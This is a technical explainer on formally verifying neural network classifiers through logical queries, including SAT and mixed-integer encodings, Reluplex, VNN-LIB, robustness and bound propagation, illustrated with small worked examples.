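# Logical queries on neural networks: equivalence, decision boundaries, robustness and model counting

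## What a trained classifier computes and what an exact query about it is

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed set. Training sets the network's numerical weights and biases. These stay fixed after training, so the network is a mathematical function that always gives the same label for the same input, and anyone who has the weights can write it out in full. A question about the network can therefore be stated as a formula, and a solver program can answer it for every input in a stated domain, including inputs nobody has tried. Such a question is called a logical query. Neural network verification studies these queries using formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software.

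A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum s. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as the map from x to f(Ax + b), where A holds the weights, b holds the biases and f is the activation function. The network is the composition of its layers. In a classifier with many labels, the last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties. With two labels, a single score and a threshold are enough.

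Exact queries have got furthest with two activation functions, the step and the ReLU.

### Binary networks

The step activation outputs 1 if s is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the network's own inputs are also 0 or 1, then every value that passes between neurons is 0 or 1, and the whole network is a Boolean function: a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n combinations of n input bits. The weights can still be any real numbers. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a single neuron, which will serve as Example 1. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and it fires (outputs 1) exactly when

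1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Three bits allow eight inputs, so the function fits in a small table.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The neuron fires on four rows. It fires when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when all three are 1. Although A and B have different weights, swapping their values never changes the output. This symmetry is easier to see from the logical description than from the weights.

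A binarized neural network (BNN) also restricts the weights to two values, usually −1 and +1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. Its neurons typically output −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, which is only a relabelling. In practice, BNNs often keep a few real-valued parameters. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) allows a rescaling step with real parameters between the weighted sum and the activation, but the layer still maps binary vectors to binary vectors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes benchmarks from this yearly contest for verification tools, including a traffic-sign classifier with 1,772,896 binary parameters and 2,368 real ones.

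### ReLU networks

The ReLU activation outputs max(0, s). A neuron with a positive sum is on and passes the sum through unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Example 2 is a network with two inputs and two such neurons,

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1,

on the square where both inputs run from −2 to 2. Its label is positive when f is at least 0. The point (1.5, −1) gives 0.5 and so a positive label, while (0.25, 0.5) gives −0.25 and a negative one.

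The activation pattern of an input records which neurons are on and which are off. Example 2 has four patterns. For a fixed pattern, each neuron that is on contributes its weighted sum and each neuron that is off contributes nothing. Combining these sums across layers gives a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An input produces a given pattern when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The first layer's inequalities apply directly to the inputs. Given the first layer's pattern, the second layer's sums are affine functions of the inputs, so its conditions are also linear inequalities, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

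| First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the square | f equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| on | off | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − 1 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | x2 − 1 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | −1 |

A ReLU network therefore computes a continuous piecewise linear function, and the pieces of the input space are its linear regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions of the term in common use and traced small errors in earlier papers to the confusion. From here on, a linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, unless stated otherwise. Other definitions depend only on where the function is affine, so two neighbouring patterns with the same affine function count as one region. In Example 2 all six definitions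 give four regions, but Stargalla and colleagues show a network with six hidden neurons that has seven regions by activation pattern and three by the definitions that merge the most. With k neurons there can be at most 2^k patterns, which suggests why exact answers can require so much computation.

### What test accuracy leaves open

The usual summary of a classifier is its test accuracy, the share of examples not used in training that it labels correctly. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute about evaluating language models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test items are only a sample of that population. The same distinction applies to any classifier.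 Both measures are averages, so neither shows how the classifier will label a particular untested input, and neither covers inputs from outside the population.

Accuracy also doesn't determine which function a network computes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) starts from the observation that many models for the same task can be about equally accurate and still differ in their individual predictions. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, from different random seeds, to tell handwritten 1s from 2s in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The test accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, which means the networks disagree on between 1.25% and 4.89% of the test images, depending on how much their errors overlap. These accuracies give no information about the rest of the 2^256 possible images. An exact computation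 over all possible images showed that it takes 11.77 pixel flips on average to change the first network's label and 3.62 to change the second's.

Nearly all of those images look like static, so their relevance to digit classification is open to question. On the test images alone the gap is smaller, 4.47 flips against 2.61. The same study also found an error on an image that looks like a digit. A network with 98.74% accuracy at telling 0s from 1s labels an image 0 whenever three particular pixels are white, whatever the other 253 pixels are. This rule covers an eighth of all possible images, including one in the study that looks like a 1 and that the network still labels 0.

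### The parts of a query and its four forms

The statement about the three pixels answers an exact query. A query consists of one or more networks, an input domain, a property of the inputs and outputs, and a quantifier, which specifies how many inputs the question is about. The answer is exact if it is true of every input in the domain, with no margin of error, for the mathematical model of the network. The program that runs on a computer differs slightly from this model because it rounds its numbers.

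The answer to a query depends on the domain as much as on the property. The neuron of Example 1 does not fire on every input with A = 1, because the sum is only 0.10 when B = 0 and C = 1. If the domain also fixes C = 0, the neuron fires on every input in it.

The property must be one we can write as a formula, which rules out the most obvious question, whether the labels are right. As Bollig points out, nobody can write a formula for when a picture shows a dog, and with such a formula we would hardly need the network. Properties we can write down include stability under small changes to an image, agreement with another network, and a loan decision that stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

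The simplest form of query is whether any input in the domain has a given property. For instance, can Example 1 fire with A = 0? Yes, when B is 1 and C is 0. The field's standard query language expresses queries in this form. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a list of network declarations followed by assertions about inputs and outputs. The query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

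Universality means that all inputs in the domain have the property. A few evaluations can wrongly suggest that this holds. Bollig gives a small ReLU network with two inputs whose purpose is hard to tell from its weights. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93), which suggests that it always returns roughly the larger input. But at (−1, −1), all three hidden neurons are off, so the network outputs its final bias of 0.07, while the larger input is −1. This point is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the property.

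A property holds for all inputs exactly when no counterexample exists, so a solver can check the property by searching for an input that satisfies its negation. Each VNN-COMP specification describes a counterexample, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means the tool has proved the property. For example, to check whether an image keeps its label under small changes, the solver searches for a slightly changed image on which any other label scores highest.

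Optimisation means finding an extreme, such as the nearest input with a different label or the largest output on the domain. For Example 2, the largest output is 3, at the corner (2, 2). We can also search for an extreme value with a solver that answers only existence questions, by asking whether any input has f at least 2, then whether any has f at least 4. Each answer narrows the range. If the quantity is a whole number, such as a number of flipped bits, the search ends at the exact value.

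A counting query returns the number of inputs that have the property. For Example 1 and the property of firing, the count is four out of eight. On a continuous domain, such as the square in Example 2, that number is usually infinite, so volume replaces the count. A counting query gives more information than an existence query, which only determines whether the count is zero. VNN-LIB has no construct for counting queries.

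Some questions combine "for every" with "there is", such as whether for every possible output there is an input that produces it. Bollig describes a richer logic that can express such questions. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle decide every sentence of that logic.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always decides the query given enough time. Definitions of both terms vary slightly across the literature. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines them only through the properties that a method declares true, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that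 always answers "proved" never misses a true property.

Many fast methods are sound and incomplete. They compute ranges that are certain to contain the network's outputs, and if the whole range satisfies the property, so does the network. If the range is too wide to show this, the method ends in what *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls a "don't know" state, though the property may still be true.

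Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but trusting a "proved" answer usually means trusting that the solver is correct. The rules that Ladner and colleagues report reflect this difference by requiring the tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample when two tools disagree. The rules award 10 points for a correct answer, deduct 150 for a wrong one, and do not penalize "unknown".

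The same asymmetry underlies three complexity classes. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) places the existence query for binarized networks in NP because the certificate is an input, which can be checked with one pass through the network. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. A universal query on a binary network is in coNP because a counterexample certifies a "no". #P contains the problems of counting certificates, such as counting the inputs that make a binary network output 1. Being able to check a certificate quickly does not guarantee that one can be found quickly, and a network with 256 input bits has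 2^256 candidates.

Four queries about trained classifiers build on these forms:

- Robustness: how far is this input from the nearest one with a different label?
- Equivalence: do these two networks give the same answer on every input in the domain?
- Decision boundary: where in the domain does the label change?
- Model counting: how many inputs in the domain have this property?

Robustness is an optimisation query, equivalence is a universal query, and model counting is a counting query. The decision boundary fits these types less neatly because the answer is a set of points. For a ReLU network, one can assemble the boundary from existence queries that check whether it passes through each linear region.

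## How a question about a network becomes a formula

To give a solver a universal query, we write one formula with three parts joined by "and". The first part restricts the inputs to the domain, the second ties the network's outputs to its inputs, and the third negates the property. Any input that makes the formula true is a counterexample. The first and third parts are usually short, but the second is long because every neuron needs its own constraints. The form of these constraints depends on the type of solver. A SAT solver takes purely Boolean formulas, a mixed-integer solver takes linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and an SMT solver takes logical combinations of statements from a theory such as linear arithmetic.

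### From a binarized neuron to clauses

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each an "or" of Boolean variables and negated variables, and looks for values that make every clause true. Narodytska and colleagues translate a binarized network into clauses exactly. The translation is easiest to follow on a single neuron. The example used here comes from *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), with the inputs renamed.

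The neuron has three inputs a, b and c, each −1 or +1, with weights +1, +1 and −1. A rescaling step then subtracts 1 from the sum, multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.1. The neuron outputs +1 when the result is at least 0:

0.1(a + b − c − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0, which simplifies to a + b − c ≥ 0.

Next we switch to Boolean variables A, B and C by substituting a = 2A − 1, and likewise for b and c. This gives A + B − C ≥ 1/2. To get rid of the minus sign, we write ¬C for 1 − C, so that −C equals ¬C − 1, and the condition becomes

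A + B + ¬C ≥ 3/2.

The left side is always a whole number, so rounding the right side up to 2 doesn't change which inputs satisfy the condition. The neuron fires exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. This is a cardinality constraint, a condition that compares the number of true statements with a threshold. After rounding, none of the neuron's real-valued parameters remain, which is why the translation can be exact. The resulting function is the same as in Example 1, where the weights were 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05.

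If V stands for "the neuron fires", six clauses express the constraint:

- (¬V ∨ A ∨ B), (¬V ∨ A ∨ ¬C), (¬V ∨ B ∨ ¬C)
- (V ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬B), (V ∨ ¬A ∨ C), (V ∨ ¬B ∨ C)

The first three mean that if the neuron fires, at least one condition in each pair is true, so at least two of the three conditions are true. The last three mean that if any two conditions are true, the neuron fires.

Suppose we want to prove that the neuron fires whenever A is 1 and C is 0. We add the domain (A true, C false) and the negated property (V false). These values make the clause (V ∨ ¬A ∨ C) false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If we drop the restriction on C, the solver finds the counterexample A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, V = 0, which matches the sixth row of the earlier table.

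Listing clauses this way is impractical for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, there would be one clause for every set of 51 conditions, or about 10^29 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which adds variables R(i, j) meaning "at least j of the first i conditions are true". R(i, j) holds if R(i − 1, j) holds, or if condition i is true and R(i − 1, j − 1) holds. Each of these rules takes a few short clauses, and the whole counter takes about 5,000 extra variables. The neuron's output is R(100, 50). For the final layer, the encoding compares labels in pairs. The difference between two labels' scores is again a weighted sum with a threshold, so each comparison is another cardinality constraint. The network outputs the label that wins all its comparisons.

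The encoding is compact but still hard to solve. A SAT solver fixes some variables and infers others from the clauses. If the neuron above is known to fire and A is 0, the solver can infer that B is 1 and C is 0. If only A is known to be 0, it can infer nothing, because V may still take either value. Most neurons are in hidden layers, where the output is unknown at first, so the solver has to guess many values before it reaches a contradiction. The 2020 study therefore changed the training so that many weights became 0, which shortens the constraints. Together with other changes, this made queries more than ten times faster on the benchmarks tested, without lowering accuracy. The method does not help with checking a network that is already trained.

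### ReLU neurons as mixed-integer constraints

A ReLU neuron outputs real numbers, so Boolean variables are not enough. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a neuron z = ReLU(s) with linear inequalities and one extra variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The encoding needs numbers l and u such that s always lies between l and u on the domain:

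z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s − l(1 − a), z ≤ u·a, a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes z ≤ s. Together with z ≥ s, this gives z = s, and z ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0. If a = 0, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0, this gives z = 0, and z ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality holds because of the bounds.

If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the domain, and z = s replaces all the inequalities. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and z = 0. Only unstable neurons, which can be in either state, need a variable a.

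Example 2 was f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 on the square from −2 to 2, with a positive label when f is at least 0. Suppose we want to prove that the label is negative whenever both inputs are at most 0.4. On the full square, l = −2 and u = 2 are valid bounds for both neurons, and the complete formula is:

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Domain | −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4, −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4 |
| First neuron | z1 ≥ x1, z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≤ x1 + 2(1 − a1), z1 ≤ 2·a1, a1 ∈ {0, 1} |
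| Second neuron | z2 ≥ x2, z2 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ x2 + 2(1 − a2), z2 ≤ 2·a2, a2 ∈ {0, 1} |
| Output | y = z1 + z2 − 1 |
| Negated property | y ≥ 0 |

Each choice of a1 and a2 corresponds to one activation pattern. With both neurons on, y is at most 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. With one on, it is at most −0.6, and with both off, it is −1. Since y never reaches 0, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If we raise the limit on the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, the case with both neurons on has a solution at (0.6, 0.6), where y = 0.2, and this point is a counterexample to the new property.

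A network with many neurons has too many cases for a solver to check them all. The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is fast to solve. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver fixes some of the a's and tries again, which is a form of branch and bound.

How well the relaxation works depends on the bounds. In the table above, a1 = 0.6 and x1 = 0.4 allow z1 to reach 1.2, although the neuron outputs 0.4. The second neuron has the same slack, so the relaxed y can reach 1.4 and the solver has to split cases. But on the query's smaller domain, neither sum exceeds 0.4, so u = 0.4 is also valid. The relaxed outputs are then at most 0.4 each, y is at most −0.2, and a single linear program proves the property.

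Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. Solving the main problem took 0.08 seconds on average with bounds computed over only the images each query allowed, and 56.47 seconds with bounds valid for all possible images. The query-specific bounds also reduced the number of subproblems the solver examined per query from about 650 to about two. Because many neurons become stable on a small domain, the method could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The encoding also covers convolutions, max-pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks, because all are piecewise linear.

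### Splitting cases only when needed

Bollig writes a ReLU neuron with input s and output z as an "or" of two cases, (s ≤ 0 and z = 0) or (s > 0 and z = s). An ordinary SMT solver accepts this formula, but in the worst case it has to check all 2^n combinations of cases for n neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead makes ReLU a basic relation of the solver's theory, so the solver can postpone choosing whether a neuron is on or off.

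Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Each neuron has two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and for a while the two may disagree. Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It runs as follows:

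1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the solver raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, which breaks the ReLU relation, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The first sum equals the input, so the input becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which fits its output of 0.

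Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a satisfying input without splitting on either neuron. Reluplex generally splits on a neuron only after repairing it several times (five in the reported experiments).

The main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, Reluplex could often infer the state of the rest from the bounds. With a four-hour limit, it solved all eight simple queries, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none.

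That comparison doesn't show that lazy splitting beats mixed-integer encodings in general. Tjeng and colleagues later used a mixed-integer encoding with tighter bounds to find the smallest label-changing perturbations 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. Current tools combine the two approaches. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to Reluplex, which recomputes bounds through the whole network each time it splits a case. Its default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far the current assignment violates each ReLU relation and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou can also pass a query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer problem, because the two solvers tend to do well on different queries.

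### How to read the solver's answer

The solver is given the negated property, so a "satisfiable" result comes with a counterexample to the original property, and an "unsatisfiable" result proves it. If we gave the solver the property from Example 2 without negating it, it might return (0, 0), where the label is negative, which would confirm the property only for that input.

Negation also swaps "and" with "or". An image keeps its label if that label scores higher than the second label, and the third, and so on. The negation is that the second label scores at least as high, or the third does, and so on, so the solver has one case for each other label. Tjeng and colleagues drop any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another, since the dropped label can never score highest.

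An "unsatisfiable" answer can mislead in two ways. If the domain constraints contradict each other, for example because of a mistyped bound, no input satisfies the formula and every property appears to hold for any network. A quick check is to run the query without the negated property, which should be satisfiable. The solver may also have a bug, so Marabou can produce a certificate for an "unsatisfiable" answer and verify it with a built-in checker. The certificate records the case splits as a tree and shows by a short linear argument that each final case is impossible. In Example 2 with both neurons on, adding x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.4 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8, but y ≥ 0 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. In the 2024 version, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features, and a formally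 verified checker was still in development.

A solver may also run out of time, leaving the property neither proved nor disproved. One ACAS Xu property sets a limit on the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved the property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

### A standard language for queries

Tools need a common format for queries, and VNN-LIB 1.0 became the usual one. Roy and colleagues list four weaknesses in it. It had no formal grammar, so different solvers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It gave no way to specify the number type. It also had no formal definition of what a query meant, so nobody could prove that a solver answered the right question.

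VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the grammar and a type system. After a line with the version number, the Example 2 query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (>= X[1] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The weights are in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic. If a query instead specifies a type such as float32, its assertions refer to the numbers the program actually uses.

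The new version also allows several networks in one query. To check that raising x1 never lowers the output of the network in Example 2, we declare the network twice and mark the second copy as equal to the first. We then search for two inputs with the same x2 where the one with the larger x1 has the smaller output. In version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into a single network file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and the solver couldn't reuse results about one copy for the other. Queries can now also constrain values inside a network, such as the output of a hidden layer.

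Defining what a query means was harder, because that depends on what the network file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore defines queries in terms of a "network theory", a list of what any file format must define: its number types, its arrays of numbers, its models, and the function each model computes. A new ONNX version then needs a new network theory but not a new version of VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of the definitions in the proof assistant Agda. A query's meaning is still only as precise as the network theory behind it, and a working group formed in 2024 to write semantics for part of ONNX had announced no release date by 2026.

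### Black-box and white-box languages

Each VNN-LIB query tests whether suitable inputs exist. Some questions can only be expressed in a richer language. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) compare two such languages in *Query languages for neural networks*.

The first is a black-box language. It is first-order logic over the real numbers with a symbol F for the network's function, so a formula can use "for every real number" and "there is a real number" but can't mention neurons or weights. Suppose a bank grants credit when F exceeds 0.9. For a rejected applicant a, this formula describes the nearest input x that would get credit, where d measures distance:

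F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)).

The second is a white-box language, which treats the network as a weighted graph and uses variables that stand for neurons. It can add up weights, which makes it similar to the database language SQL. It can express questions such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or which neurons we could remove with almost no effect on the output for a given input. The black-box language can't express either question, since two networks may compute the same function with different neurons.

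The main theorem shows that, for ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers, every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic has an equivalent white-box query. White-box formulas can therefore express properties such as robustness for these networks, even though they cannot contain the quantifier "for every real number".

The proof idea is easiest to see with one input and one hidden layer. A hidden neuron with input weight w and bias b switches on or off at x = −b/w, and the graph of F is a straight line between neighbouring switching points. To check that F never exceeds 70 on any of the infinitely many inputs, it is enough to check its values at the switching points, which are given by finitely many neurons, and its slopes at the two ends. With more inputs, the neurons divide the input space into cells, and the proof identifies each cell by a short list of neurons.

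If the number of layers is not fixed, the white-box language can't even express that F(0) = 0, because it has no way to repeat a step an unknown number of times. The white-box language can, however, express that the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero, which the black-box language cannot. The equivalent white-box query also depends on the number of inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee a fast method for images with thousands of pixels.

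*SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) tries the idea in an ordinary database. One table holds the neurons with their biases, and another holds the connections with their weights. SQL queries run a digit classifier on an image and find neurons whose incoming weights are all close to zero. For a one-input network that approximates a sine wave, queries also recover the exact switching points and slopes. The paper demonstrates verification only for one input and one hidden layer, so it shows that the approach works but not that it can compete with dedicated solvers.

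### Languages for explaining decisions

Questions about why a classifier gave a particular label often concern partial inputs, in which some features have no value. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, designed a logic called FOIL for classifiers with Boolean features. It has two basic relations: Pos(x) means that x is a complete input with a positive label, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value. For a loan model with seven features, this query asks whether a married applicant without children can get a loan:

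∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x).

The symbol ⊥ marks a feature with no value, the 0 means "no children", and the 1 means "married". FOIL can also define a sufficient reason, a part of an input that fixes the label whatever the other features are. In Example 1, A = 1 and C = 0 is a sufficient reason for firing, by the clauses given earlier.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, proved that no FOIL formula can define the sufficient reason with the fewest features, even for decision trees. They also proved that some fixed FOIL formulas are harder to evaluate on decision trees than the NP problems that SAT solvers handle. Their new language, ExplAIner, can compare partial inputs by their number of features, and it restricts how formulas combine "for every" and "there is". A fixed number of SAT-solver calls then answers any given ExplAIner query.

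That guarantee applies only to models for which a computer can quickly check whether all completions of a partial input get the same label. Decision trees and some tractable circuits allow this. For a neural network, the check is itself a universal query, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

### Concepts that have no usable formula

Bollig's point about pictures of dogs also applies to "every image of a stop sign gets the label 'stop sign'", and none of these languages avoids the problem. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, so in principle a formula could list all the ones that show a stop sign, but nobody can write that list. Narodytska and colleagues therefore treat the true labels as coming from an unknown function. Verification replaces the concept with something we can write down, and each replacement loses part of the original meaning.

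The most common replacement is a set of labelled photographs, each with a neighbourhood of all images within a small distance of it. The query is whether the network gives every image in a neighbourhood the photograph's label. This leaves out stop signs that look unlike any of the photographs, and even some simple changes to the photographs themselves. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by up to 0.1. Brightening the whole image by 0.2 takes it out of the neighbourhood, though it still shows a stop sign. A neighbourhood can also be too large. If each pixel may change by up to 0.5, every neighbourhood contains the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can satisfy the query for both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

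Formulas come closer to the intended meaning when the inputs are measured quantities. The inputs of ACAS Xu include the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates into a few inequalities. Even so, a formula can be stricter than intended. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found correct counterexamples in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

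A third option is to compare the network's outputs with each other, which requires no true labels. Bollig's fairness formula requires two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, to get the same decision. But a network can satisfy this formula and still discriminate through a feature that correlates with gender, such as occupation. A classifier that gives every input the same label also satisfies the formula and is perfectly robust.

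Finally, a second network can stand in for the concept. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the query "whenever the large network's top label is 'stop sign', so is the small network's". A proof covers every image in the domain, but it shows only that the small network matches the large one's "stop sign" labels, including any that are wrong.

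## Robustness: how far an input is from a change of label

Instance robustness is the distance from a given input to the nearest input in the domain with a different label. How we measure that distance depends on the kind of input.

For Boolean inputs, we measure distance by the number of flipped bits, which is the Hamming distance. The neuron in Example 1 fires when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. At A = 0, B = 0, C = 1 none of them is true, so it takes two flips to make the neuron fire. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 all three are true, and it takes two flips to stop it. Each of the other six inputs is one flip away from a change of label.

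For real-valued inputs, we measure distance with a norm. The max-norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, the Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, and the 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes. In Example 2, f(0, 0) = −1, so the origin has a negative label. The closest positive input is (0.5, 0.5), at max-norm distance 0.5 and Euclidean distance about 0.71. In the 1-norm its distance is 1, and several other points tie with it. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm is given. The max-norm is the usual choice in verification because the inputs within distance ε of a point form a box, with one lower and one upper limit per coordinate.

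Most tools answer a yes/no version of this question for a fixed radius. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) calls a network ε-robust at an input if every input within distance ε gets the same label, a property known as local robustness. At the origin of Example 2, it holds for ε = 0.4 but fails for ε = 0.5, since f(0.5, 0.5) = 0 and 0 counts as positive. At (1, 1), which is labelled positive, it holds for ε = 0.5 and fails for anything larger. The instance robustness there is 0.5 as a limit, because no nearest counterexample exists.

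Global robustness compares pairs of inputs instead of fixing one of them. In the definition Fukuda and colleagues use, whenever two inputs in the domain differ by at most ε in the max-norm, the output differs by at most δ. The definition limits the change in output rather than requiring close inputs to share a label, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Example 2 satisfies it for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, since neither ReLU can change by more than its input does. The motivating case in their paper is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not produce very different control actions.

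### Bound propagation

The way to prove local robustness with the least computation is to find, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value for every input in the domain. For a classifier, the last step is to bound the margin, which is the current label's score minus a rival's. If the margin stays above zero for every rival, the label can't change.

Take the small network r(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on inputs from −1 to 1. Plain interval arithmetic goes as follows:

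1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) does too.
2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 and at most 2 − 0, which gives the range [−1, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. The interval answer is sound but too wide, because its upper end combines ReLU(x + 1) = 2, which happens only at x = 1, with ReLU(x) = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0. Intervals don't capture the dependence between neurons that share an input, and the resulting error can grow over many layers until the result is useless.

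Linear bound propagation keeps some of that connection by bounding each neuron between two affine functions of the input. In r, the first neuron is on over the whole domain, so it outputs exactly x + 1. The second is unstable. Its graph lies below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting these bounds gives

(x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 ≤ r(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx.

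The left side simplifies to (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. The right side is 1 + (1 − α)x, which is at most 2 − α. With α = 0 the range is [0, 2], and with α = 1 it is exactly [0, 1].

For deeper networks, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards, replacing neurons with their linear bounds until only the inputs remain. The last step finds the minimum of an affine function a·x + c on a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, which is a·x̂ − |a|·ε + c (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). These steps are matrix arithmetic, so they run fast on graphics processors (GPUs).

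### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier splits it into cases. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual loop for local robustness:

1. Compute bounds for the current problem. If they prove the property, this case is finished.
2. If they don't, take the input that the bounds point to as a possible violation and run the network on it. If the violation is real, the property is false and the search ends.
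3. If it was a false alarm, split the problem into two subproblems and return to step 1 for each.

The property holds once no subproblem is left.

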